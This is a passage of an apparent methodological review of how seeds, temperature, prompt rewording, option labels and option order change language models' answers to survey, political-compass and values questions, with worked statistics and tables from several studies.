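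Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They asked ten questions on topics such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride. They kept the questions fixed and varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the question. They wrote 30 versions of it, combining three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being", "a typical person" and "a world citizen". The neutral tone only introduced the survey question, the friendly tone invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative tone told it to answer directly and decisively. They also asked each question ten times under one fixed prompt with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random choice of words.

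For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

The two terms in the numerator are the standard deviations of the answers across the ten seeds and across the 30 prompts. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question, so it measures how far apart the models are. When the ratio is above 1, the noise is larger than the differences between models that a cultural comparison relies on.

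Three of the 120 model-question pairs have no ratio because of refusals. The median ratio for the other 117 was 0.87, with 49 (42%) above 1 and 14 above 2. The highest, 5.56, was for AceGPT-7B on abortion, but this is based on only five valid repeats and nine valid prompts. The ratio exceeded 1 on nine of the ten questions for Yi-6B and on none for Qwen2.5-3B. Size and reputation were poor predictors of the ratio, since it exceeded 1 on six questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

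Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the neutral tone. Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11. Random sampling can't explain Mistral's shift, because Nguyen and Ahmad ran it at temperature zero in this part of the study. Refusals may have contributed, since only 18 of its 30 answers about God were valid. All ten models with enough valid answers to appear on the map were on the self-expression side under the neutral tone, as earlier studies had found. That broad finding holds up, but claims about which of two models is closer to a particular country, such as Sweden, are much less reliable.

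The count of 49 depends partly on how the ratio combines the two kinds of noise. Nguyen and Ahmad add the standard deviations, a strict rule they chose deliberately as an upper bound. If the two sources are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the summed variances, which is smaller. With standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.9 and a signal of 1, their rule gives a ratio of 1.2, while the square root gives 0.95, which would pass. Using the square root with their published standard deviations still leaves about 37 of the 117 pairs (32%) above 1, and so unreliable.

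The two stages also did not separate the noise cleanly for every model. The open-weight models answered the 30 prompts at temperature zero, so their prompt spread contains little or no sampling noise. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered them at their default temperatures, so their prompt spread includes sampling noise, which the ratio counts again in the seed term. Claude Sonnet 4.6's spread across seeds is zero on every question because of how the study ran it, so its ratios, by contrast, are probably too low. These differences make comparisons between the hosted and open-weight models unreliable.

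The ratio also depends on which other models are in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable under 25 of the 29 alternative prompts, yet its ratio on that question was only 0.57, because the models' average answers were far apart. If the outlying models were replaced with more similar ones, Claude's ratio would rise even if its answers stayed the same. Finally, part of the prompt variance may be reasonable, because some of the 30 prompts arguably call for different answers. A world citizen, for example, might well answer differently from an average person.

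### Deciding where to spend the calls

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, turns the same decomposition into a way of planning studies. The researcher first runs a small pilot that combines all the factors likely to matter, such as several prompts, questions and repeats. The pilot gives an estimate of each variance, and a formula then predicts the error of any larger design. For one model at a fixed temperature, with $N$ questions, $K$ prompts and $R$ repeats, the core of that formula is

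$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{qp}^2}{NK} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NKR}.$$

Adding questions shrinks every term except $\sigma_p^2/K$. A study with thousands of questions and one prompt therefore produces a very narrow confidence interval, centred on the result for that prompt. Messing demonstrates this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models' answers is better, but with language models as judges instead of people. With one judge, one prompt and 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, they contained that average more often because they were wider. Intervals that accounted for the choice of judge and prompt still contained it at least 95% of the time.

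In Messing's applications, the prompt was also not always the main source of variance. In a safety test where three models judged whether responses were acceptable, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the final score and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. In MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%, and differences between questions for about 80%. The best plan for MMLU was to use every available question before adding prompts. At larger budgets, this had about half the error of using one prompt throughout. Asking each question three times under one prompt was worse still, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best plan.

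The MMLU figure of 2.7% excludes a fifth prompt, which Messing dropped because it changed the answer format. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and marking the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. The reliability of an estimate of prompt variance therefore depends on which prompts are treated as equivalent, and one bad paraphrase can account for most of the estimate.

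A pilot with few prompts will also give a poor estimate of the prompt variance. Kishore's simulated example with four prompts gives a variance of 0.053, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.016 to 0.996, which is too wide to plan with. Kishore suggests six to ten checked paraphrases. Messing's percentages come from tasks judged against correct answers, safety rules or human votes, so researchers who study values should run their own pilot instead of reusing them.

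### Why temperature zero hides the noise

Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated answers match, so any flip between two wordings is in a sense caused by the prompt. But it also changes how large the effect looks. A rewording that lowers the probability of the first option from 55% to 45% flips every answer, while a larger drop from 95% to 55% flips none.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in test scores. The example is a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeating each question could have averaged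 out the sampling noise, but it can't reduce the variance between questions.

Feng and colleagues found the same trade-off between prompts in real models. They gave Qwen3.6-27B 40 comparisons to judge under 48 prompts. Two replies to the same prompt disagreed about 35% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 0.6% of the time at 0. Lowering the temperature also raised the corrected estimate of the prompt effect from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate was 0.055 at both temperatures because the fall in sampling noise happened to cancel the rise in the prompt effect. Gemma4-31B also became more repeatable and more dependent on the prompt, but the changes were smaller.

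On a values question, by contrast, sampling can change a model's answer even when changing the prompt does not. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Qwen2.5-3B gave the same rating for the importance of God under all 30 prompts at temperature zero. Over ten runs of a single prompt at temperature 1, its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.97 points on the ten-point scale. The identical ratings at temperature zero show that none of the prompts changed the model's top answer, but the prompts may still have changed the probabilities of the possible answers.

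Even at temperature zero, hosted models do not always give the same reply to the same prompt. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round the results, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then change too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) both trace differing outputs at temperature zero to these batch effects. A retest baseline is therefore still worth running at temperature zero.

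Some newer models no longer let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for developers who use models through OpenRouter, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature the user sets. Researchers studying such a model's values have to repeat their prompts and measure the sampling noise.

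## Rewording the question and the instruction

In tests on models from 2023, changing a word or two in the instruction moved a model's political position by more than the distance between two American presidential candidates. Tests on larger and newer models have mostly found smaller effects, but the studies counted changes so differently that their figures are hard to compare directly.

### "Opinion", "view" and "perspective"

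In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 in ten versions. All ten had the same 62 propositions and four answer options, and differed only in how they asked for the model's answer. Different versions asked for its "opinion", "view", "thoughts" or "perspective" on each proposition, or how it "perceives" the proposition.

Mistral and GPT-3.5 scored as economically left and socially libertarian in every version, but their exact positions depended on the wording. Negative scores mean left on the test's economic axis and libertarian on its social axis. Mistral scored −3.6 and −5.2 when the prompt asked for its "perspective", and −6.0 and −3.5 when it asked how the model "perceives" the propositions. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 and −1.9 with "perceives", and −3.2 and −4.4 when the prompt told it to state its opinion. Each of these shifts is about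 three units, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

Compared with the wording at the other extreme, "perceives" made both models less libertarian, but it made Mistral more left-wing and GPT-3.5 less left-wing. "Perceives" may ask for something slightly different from the other words, but that difference should push both models the same way.

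Rewording the prompt also reversed some individual answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Each model's answers to the remaining propositions stayed on the same side in all ten versions of the prompt, so the instability was concentrated in part of the test. When the models wrote short opinion pieces instead of picking an option, rewording the request still produced contradictions on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral.

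Of the twelve earlier articles that had given the Political Compass to a language model, only three tested anything beyond repeating the same prompt. One of them, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), negated the propositions. GPT-3.5 stayed left-libertarian but moved much closer to the centre. A respondent with firm positions would have reversed every answer and finished in the same place, so some of GPT-3.5's answers probably did not follow the meaning of the proposition. Ceron and colleagues (2024) also tested statements with reversed meanings and, according to the review of earlier work in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), compared personal with impersonal instructions.

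### Free and forced answers

Most of those twelve articles used an instruction that pressed the model to pick one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and the options without telling them to choose. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT versions never picked an option, and the fourth GPT version did so once. The three Llama 2 models chose an option for between 6.5% and 45.2% of the propositions, and the two Mistral models for 71.0% and 75.8%.

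In a sample of 100 replies without a valid choice, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, but 63% went on to argue both sides and 22% argued one side. Only 6% refused to answer at all.

Röttger and colleagues then increased the pressure in four steps. They first told the model to answer only with the label, then added that it had to pick one of the four options, then warned that the user would otherwise lose their job, and finally that the user's grandmother would die as well. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the propositions under each instruction. The Llama 2 models complied with the first two instructions but not with the two that included warnings. The GPT-4 models gave almost no valid answers under any of the four. The ten-version experiment used the job warning, so its results describe two models under that pressure.

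Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model would not take a side by default, researchers cannot justify drawing conclusions about it from the side it takes under pressure. This may go a little far, since a person who would rather not answer can still lean one way. But a forced answer does not show what an ordinary user would get, and a table of political scores does not show that the model normally declined to answer.

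Removing the same kind of instruction made almost no difference in a medical setting. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 clinical dilemmas, each reviewed by two physicians, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge the patient. The model plays an experienced physician and recommends one of two courses of action. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose, about 99% of the replies from ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, still recommended one of the two. The setting may help explain this, since a patient's case calls for a decision, unlike a statement such as "the rich are too highly taxed". But these models are also about two years newer than the ones that declined to rate political propositions, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

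### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases in a survey

In their World Values Survey experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues ran 167,400 simulated interviews to compare many kinds of change to the prompt. They reported eleven changes in an earlier version of the study and ten in the latest, from October 2025. The interview total matches eleven, because nine models, 62 questions, 25 repeats and twelve versions of each prompt (the original and eleven changes) multiply to 167,400.

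The table shows the main changes, using the survey's question on how important family is in the respondent's life.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Swapped letters | "very" becomes "evry" |
| Neighbouring key | "life" becomes "lide" |
| Random character | "life" becomes "liae" |
| Synonym | "significant" replaces "important" |
| Paraphrase | "How important is family to you?" |
| Reversed options | "Not important at all" comes before "Very important" |
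| Combined | The paraphrase with the reversed options |

Gemini-1.5-Pro and Llama-3.3-70B were the most robust. They often gave exactly the same split of replies on more than half of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B did so on fewer than 5%. The combined change altered the replies to the most questions in every model except Phi-3.5-mini. In most models, paraphrasing changed the replies more than substituting synonyms did. Among the typos, swapped letters had the smallest effect, perhaps because people often make that mistake and the training text contains many examples of it. Reversing the options, or adding or removing a middle one, had a larger effect than removing the "Don't know" option or adding an emotional plea.

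The plea told the model that the question was very important to the researcher's work and that it had better not refuse. It had no effect or slightly reduced refusals in the larger models, but Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B refused more often on most topics. Some questions produced few answers to compare. Even with the original wording, Qwen2.5-7B gave no usable answer in 91.3% of cases on the perception of elections.

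Reversing the order of the options revealed a position bias in all nine models, which chose the same option more often when it came last than when it came first. Each option kept its number when it moved, so a change of label cannot explain the bias. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was more than 2,000%. The option must therefore have started with less than 5% of the choices, and the increase alone does not show how often the model chose it when it came last.

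Nearly all the models also reproduced their original split of answers less often on a ten-point scale than on a four-point one. Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that having more options makes models easier to disturb, but exact matches also become rarer by chance. If a model divides its replies 50%, 30% and 20% among three options, two batches of 25 replies to the same prompt would match exactly only about 2% of the time, compared with about 12% for a 60–40 split between two options.

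Adding a middle option moved the average answers of Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Mistral-7B towards the centre, but had no consistent effect on smaller models. Removing "Don't know" barely affected the larger models, but the answers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B moved slightly towards the centre, possibly because the models could no longer decline to answer.

The ranking of the changes is more informative than the percentages, but it also depends on how strong the researchers made each change. In the published example, the random typos garble about half the words, which is far worse than most careless typing. Gemini-1.5-Flash wrote the paraphrases, and Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed the meaning and that several human raters should have checked them.

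### Where rewording changed less

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, with several paraphrases of each, for a total of over 8,000 counting every wording and translation. Two of the researchers read all the English paraphrases and removed only three for changing the meaning. Models with at least 34 billion parameters, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, were at least as consistent across paraphrases as 81 people who answered the same questions on controversial American topics.

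The comparison favours the models, because the researchers recorded the models' answers as probabilities, while people could only tick an answer. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 40%, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.03. A person who is just as undecided may tick "yes" for one wording and "no" for the other, which gives a divergence of 1. The models' good result is therefore partly due to the absence of sampling noise.

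The chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. A study that uses only divisive questions will therefore find more instability than one with a broader selection. The choice of topics may have contributed to the instability on the Political Compass, which consists largely of disputed propositions.

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. The models could answer only yes, no or neither, with random sampling turned off. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent across paraphrases but disagreed with the other models more often.

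Chandak and colleagues measured the effect of wording alongside a retest baseline and a positive control. In each clinical case, they reworded the phrases that expressed a value, such as a patient's wish to avoid treatment. They reworded one phrase at a time, changing between 20% and 100% of the words and leaving the rest of the case the same. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every version ten times at a temperature of 1. The researchers counted how often a reply differed from the model's majority recommendation for the original case.

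| Version of the case | Replies that departed from the majority |
|---|---|
| Identical text, asked again | 3% |
| Reworded value phrase, at any of five strengths | Below 9% |
| Value phrase with its meaning reversed | 23% |

The effect of rewording grew only slightly as more words changed. Chandak and colleagues also found no significant difference between the reworded cases as a group and the retest baseline. Their test compares ranks, however, and could easily have missed a small effect in a few cases. With ten replies per case, a 3% baseline means that at least about 70% of cases had no replies that differed from the majority. The baseline is probably also slightly too low, because the researchers appear to have used the same replies to determine the majority and to count departures from it.

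Reversing a phrase, for instance so that the patient prefers the other treatment, changed only 23% of the recommendations. This can be reasonable, because the other considerations in the case stayed the same. But it means that the fair comparison for a paraphrase's effect is 23%, not 100%. After subtracting the baseline, the change rate was about 20 percentage points for reversals and up to 6 for rewording. The models responded more to meaning than to wording, but by a smaller margin than "below 9%" suggests on its own.

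### Defining the value

Prompts that ask about a value by name often include a definition, which can also be reworded. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* compared the effect of the definition with that of the surrounding context. GPT-4o-mini read 50 scenarios in which someone asks for advice, and judged whether the advice should encourage or discourage each of Schwartz's ten values. It did this under twelve prompts, which combined three roles, two sets of definitions and two answer scales. The model acted as a plain assistant, as an advisor, or as someone imagining themselves in the situation. One set gave textbook definitions, and the other described how each value would show up in advice.

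After the researchers reduced both scales to encourage, neutral and discourage, 92.3% of answers across all twelve prompts matched the most common answer for the same scenario and value. Agreement averaged 93.1% among prompts with the same role and 94.9% among prompts with the same definitions, so keeping the definitions fixed removed more of the disagreement than keeping the role fixed. The true difference may be larger, because small groups tend to agree more by chance, and each role appeared in only four prompts while each set of definitions appeared in six.

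The definitions based on advice produced 97.5% agreement, compared with 92.2% for the textbook ones. The researchers still chose the textbook definitions for their main experiments, because the advice-based ones mentioned recommending or encouraging something to the user, which might have nudged the model towards answering "encourage". High agreement can come from a clear definition or from one that suggests the answer. Changing a definition may also change what the value means, so it is less clearly a surface change than giving the model a new role.

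### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains some of the difference. Röttger and colleagues found contradictions in a model with 7 billion parameters and in GPT-3.5, while Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers in models with at least 34 billion. The largest models were also the steadiest in the survey experiment. But Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that alignment methods and the design of a model's reasoning matter more than size alone. Five models are too few to settle this, especially as the makers of several do not publish their size. Llama 3 70B was among the more sensitive models in their study, yet Moore and colleagues counted it as fairly consistent. These results are compatible because Alhetelah and Ahmad compared it with newer models, while Moore and colleagues compared it with people.

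Models seem to answer more consistently about concrete cases than about abstract statements. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave four models Schwartz's 40 portraits and 1,613 everyday scenarios that required a choice between two actions. They asked each question ten times in its original wording and ten times in each of five paraphrases. The table gives the share of questions on which the ten answers to the same prompt were not all the same.

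| Model | Portraits, original | Portraits, paraphrased | Scenarios, original | Scenarios, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 78.5% | 29.3% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

Three of the four models were much steadier on the scenarios than on the portraits. The number of options may explain this gap as well as concreteness does, since the portraits have six possible ratings and the scenarios only two actions. Du, Sun and colleagues suspect the number of options. Separating the two explanations would require abstract and concrete questions with the same answer scale.

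The choice of measure can make similar results look very different. GPT-3.5's 23 contradictory propositions, 37% of the test, include every proposition on which at least one of ten wordings produced the opposite answer. Ten wordings form 45 pairs. If one wording disagrees with the other nine, 9 pairs (20%) produce opposite answers, and if the wordings split evenly, 25 pairs (56%) do. GPT-3.5's 37% therefore means that its answer flips between two wordings about 7% to 21% of the time. For Mistral, with 14 contradictory propositions, the rate is about 5% to 13%. The lower ends of these ranges are close to the rates that Chandak and colleagues found in models from 2026. The exact-match measure in the survey experiment is even stricter than the count of contradictory propositions, while divergences between probabilities are much more lenient.

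The way a program reads answers can also exaggerate sensitivity. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring methods that compared token probabilities or required answers in an exact form. When another language model judged the answers, scores varied much less between templates. Questions about values have no correct answer, but a rigid program can still misread the replies, for example by discarding one that clearly agrees but does not name an option.

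Finally, the studies differ in whether they measured sampling noise. In the small models tested by Du, Sun and colleagues, the ten answers varied about as much with the original wording as with a paraphrase. If the study had collected only one answer to each version from Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, many apparent effects of rewording would have been noise. But sampling noise does not explain the changes in Mistral-7B, which gave the same rating all ten times for every portrait. After small changes to the prompt, only 20.5% of its ratings still matched the original, compared with about 17% expected from picking one of the six ratings at random. The measure counts a one-point shift as a full change, so the ratings may not have moved far.

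## Option labels and option order

Moving an answer option or renaming its label doesn't change the wording of the question or its options, so any change in the answer is hard to attribute to a change in meaning. *Label bias* is a tendency to choose an option because of its label, and *position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list.

In an ordinary lettered list, researchers cannot tell a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because A always comes first and, with four options, D always comes last. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from scientific papers, the system under test chose A and B 8 times each, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. It may have favoured the letter D or the last place. Shuffling the options does not separate these explanations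 if the researcher then letters them from the top again.

### Crossing labels with places

Researchers have to vary labels and positions independently to separate their effects. Suppose a question asks whether family or work matters more. The table shows four versions of the option list and the answers of three imaginary models, each of which follows a single rule.

| First line | Second line | Always picks A | Always picks the first line | Prefers family |
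|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Family | B. Work | Family | Family | Family |
| A. Work | B. Family | Work | Work | Family |
| B. Family | A. Work | Work | Family | Family |
| B. Work | A. Family | Family | Work | Family |

The top two rows show the usual swap test. A model that chooses by letter and a model that chooses by position give the same answers in those rows, and their answers differ only in the bottom two.

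Real models usually mix the rules. If a model picks family with probabilities of 0.90, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60 in the four rows, family averages 0.75 when it is labelled A and 0.65 when it is labelled B, a label effect of 10 points. It averages 0.85 on the first line and 0.55 on the second, an order effect of 30 points. The swap test would show only their sum, a gap of 40 points. The test can also miss both biases when they cancel out. If the model favoured B by 30 points and the first line by 30 points, it could pick family 70% of the time in both of the top two rows and look unbiased.

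Four options can appear in 24 orders with 24 labellings, making 576 prompts. Four well-chosen prompts are enough to put each option and each label in each position once, and to pair each option with each label once. Some researchers randomise instead. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which includes moral choices among its comparisons, shows each pair of items in both orders and gives the items random identifiers.

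### Knowledge tests

A model that favours one option may be responding to the option's label or to its position. In 2023, the common view was that models favour certain positions. Researchers had found, for example, that GPT-4 tended to prefer the reply from "Assistant 1" when it compared two replies, but that reply was both numbered 1 and shown first. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two explanations in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Moving every correct answer to A raised LLaMA-30B's MMLU score from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest when the correct answer was always C (74.2%) and lowest when it was always D (60.9%).

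Those results don't separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, so Zheng and colleagues ran two more experiments. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option. They calculated the model's accuracy separately for each option that could be correct, and measured bias as the standard deviation of those accuracies in percentage points. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

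| Option list | Unevenness, MMLU | Unevenness, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% |

Shuffling the letters barely evened out the model's accuracy across them, although it should have done so if the model had been following positions. Removing the letters almost eliminated the unevenness. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and irregular. Without letters, little bias remained in GPT-3.5 Turbo or LLaMA-13B, but a good deal remained in LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the unevenness on two of the tests, which suggests that label bias and position bias had been partly offsetting each other.

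Removing the letters also changes how the model answers, which may account for part of the improvement. The model must write out an option, or the researcher must compare the probabilities of whole options. Shuffling the letters makes the list look odd, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

Some later tests have found that an option's position matters more than its label. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) had models guess the answers to legal questions from the options alone, under different sets of labels. A Claude Sonnet model favoured the last option under every set, and the labels changed only the strength of this bias, which ranged from 0.310 to 0.477. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models favoured options near the start of lists of up to 160, even when the numbering ran backwards.

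In *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), models picked the moral of a fable from five options. DeepSeek V3 chose the last option 14% of the time, although it was correct 20% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B chose the second option too often. GPT-4o's choices closely matched the distribution of correct answers. The paper calls these skews token bias, but they appeared with both letter and number labels, so position bias seems a better description.

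According to research reviewed in *GYROval*, people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. A language model neither reads nor hears in the human sense, so it is not obvious which position it would favour. Rupprecht and colleagues found that all nine models they tested tended to favour the last option.

### World Values Survey questions

Questions about values have no correct answers, so researchers cannot use accuracy to measure bias. Shen and colleagues instead compared each model's answers before and after a change to the prompt. They used 206 World Values Survey questions and ten models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, plus plain text-completion versions of three of the models. They read each answer in three ways, from the label probabilities, from whole-answer perplexity and from ten written replies sampled at a temperature of 1.

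Shen and colleagues also used three prompt styles. The first was a plain instruction to answer with a letter. The second started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and the third began with a solved example about which animal lives in water. The table shows how often some models' answers changed between two styles when they read the answers from the label probabilities.

| Model | Flip rate between prompt styles |
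|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% |
| Bloomz-7B | 63.1% |

The largest models gave the most consistent answers, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama changed its answers more often than the smaller Llama.

Shen and colleagues also reversed the options, so that "Very important" went with D instead of A, and separately replaced the letters with other labels such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. They averaged each model's answers over the three prompt styles before comparing these versions. The option changes still moved the answers considerably, again least in the largest models. Models that were sensitive to prompt style were usually sensitive to option changes too. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two flip rates was 0.90 when measured from label probabilities, 0.93 from written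 replies and 0.65 from whole answers.

Whole-answer perplexity was the steadiest of the three readouts. Part of this steadiness comes from the formula, which averages over tokens and so flattens the distribution over options. If one five-token answer is 32 times as probable as another, the ratio per token is only 2, and the two options get shares of 67% and 33% instead of 97% and 3%. Divergences between flatter distributions tend to be smaller. Flattening does not lower flip rates in the same way, so they are the fairer comparison. With Llama and Qwen models, written replies were steadier than label probabilities, even though only the written replies contain sampling noise.

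An apparent label bias can also come from a mistake in the researcher's code, because using the token for "A" with a leading space instead of the one without it can change over half of a model's answers.

Shen and colleagues treat reversing the options as a test of position bias, but the reversal also gives each option a new label. Only the change from letters to numbers varies a single factor. The study shows that the way options are listed affects answers about values, but not how much of the effect is due to position.

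### Labels without any meaning

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (November 2026) separated the effects of labels and order by removing the content from the options. It asked 59 model versions to choose among identifiers such as ZK, MP, RV and QT, and told them that the identifiers meant nothing. The order varied over 50 requests, so a habit of choosing certain identifiers could be distinguished from a habit of choosing certain positions.

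| Model | Usable answers | Chose RV | Chose the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of Cohere Command | 48 | 47 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 50 | 11 | 50 |

The Cohere model tended to choose the option with a particular label wherever that label appeared in the list, while Grok 3 tended to choose whichever option came first. This difference would not have been visible in an ordinary lettered list, where each letter always has the same position.

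Across all models, choices were uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests. The rate was 55% for arbitrary identifiers, 79% for ordered labels such as A1, and 78% for familiar words such as "risky". So replacing letters with meaningless codes may reduce label bias but will not remove it. *ABCD* (2026) suggests that labelling options with "X" can introduce a bias because people often use X to mark wrong answers.

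Models also showed position bias, choosing the first option more often than expected in 266 of 711 tests and less often in 211. Because these biases run in opposite directions, averaging the models would make position bias look much weaker than it is in any one of them.

These tests show the biases at their strongest because the model must choose without a reason to prefer any option. The same study also gave 41 model versions 60 reasoning questions, where the content does matter. Each question appeared in its original form, with new labels, with its options in a new order, and once more unchanged. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often answers changed with new labels or a new order than on the unchanged repeat.

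| Group of model versions | New labels | New order |
|---|---|---|
| 18 versions, temperature set to 0 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 further versions, temperature set to 0 | 11.8 | 16.6 |
| 13 versions, temperature not set | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The groups contain different models, so temperature may not explain the difference. In the last group, labels and order had almost no effect beyond ordinary variation, so models are not inevitably sensitive to them. An overall score can also hide this sensitivity. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after relabelling, but 11 of its answers changed. Five became wrong, five became right, and one moved between two wrong options. Repeating the questions unchanged altered four answers.

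### Indifference or habit

These findings suggest that a model falls back on an option's label or position when it has no strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues argue this for choices between two outcomes. If a model answers A in both orders, they treat it as indifferent and count the pair as a tie. Utility models fitted to both orders together predicted new choices better than those fitted to one order, which supports their reading. The effect was rarer in larger models but still present in frontier models of early 2025. Because swapping the options changes both the letter and the position of each, the test cannot show which of the two an indifferent model follows.

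Option labels and order can affect a model's answers even when it is not indifferent between the options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* independently varied the form of the question, the order of the answers and their labels, using moral dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards answering "no" when "yes" was listed first. It tended to answer "no" whether the question asked if it approved of an action or opposed it. The paper attributed 0.70 of this bias to the word "no" and 0.21 to its position at the end of the list. Yet when the same model rated the actions on numerical scales, it was strongly for some and strongly against others. Because the bias was averaged over 18 dilemmas, the few on which the model was undecided cannot account for all of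 it.

The direction of position bias also depended on the labels. With yes and no as answers, the Gemini models leaned towards the first option, and the Claude models with a sizeable position bias leaned towards the last. With other pairs of labels, the same model could lean the other way.

Option order can have a small effect overall and still matter for a particular option. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 cultural dilemmas with ten options each, and rotated the options so that each appeared about equally often in every position. The overall effect of position was negligible by a standard measure of association. But when models chose the option representing Confucian Asia, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Always listing that option first would have noticeably inflated its popularity.

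### Models trained on numbered options

An October 2026 experiment shows that a model can learn an opinion together with the answer format. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on American opinion questions. Each comparison used two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of training answers that matched the first group's majority view from 0% to 100%. The study's agreement score is the percentage of the model's answers that matched the first group's majority, out of those that matched either group's. If training works, this score should rise with the first group's share of the training answers.

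All the training questions used numbered options. The study then asked the questions again with four altered templates.

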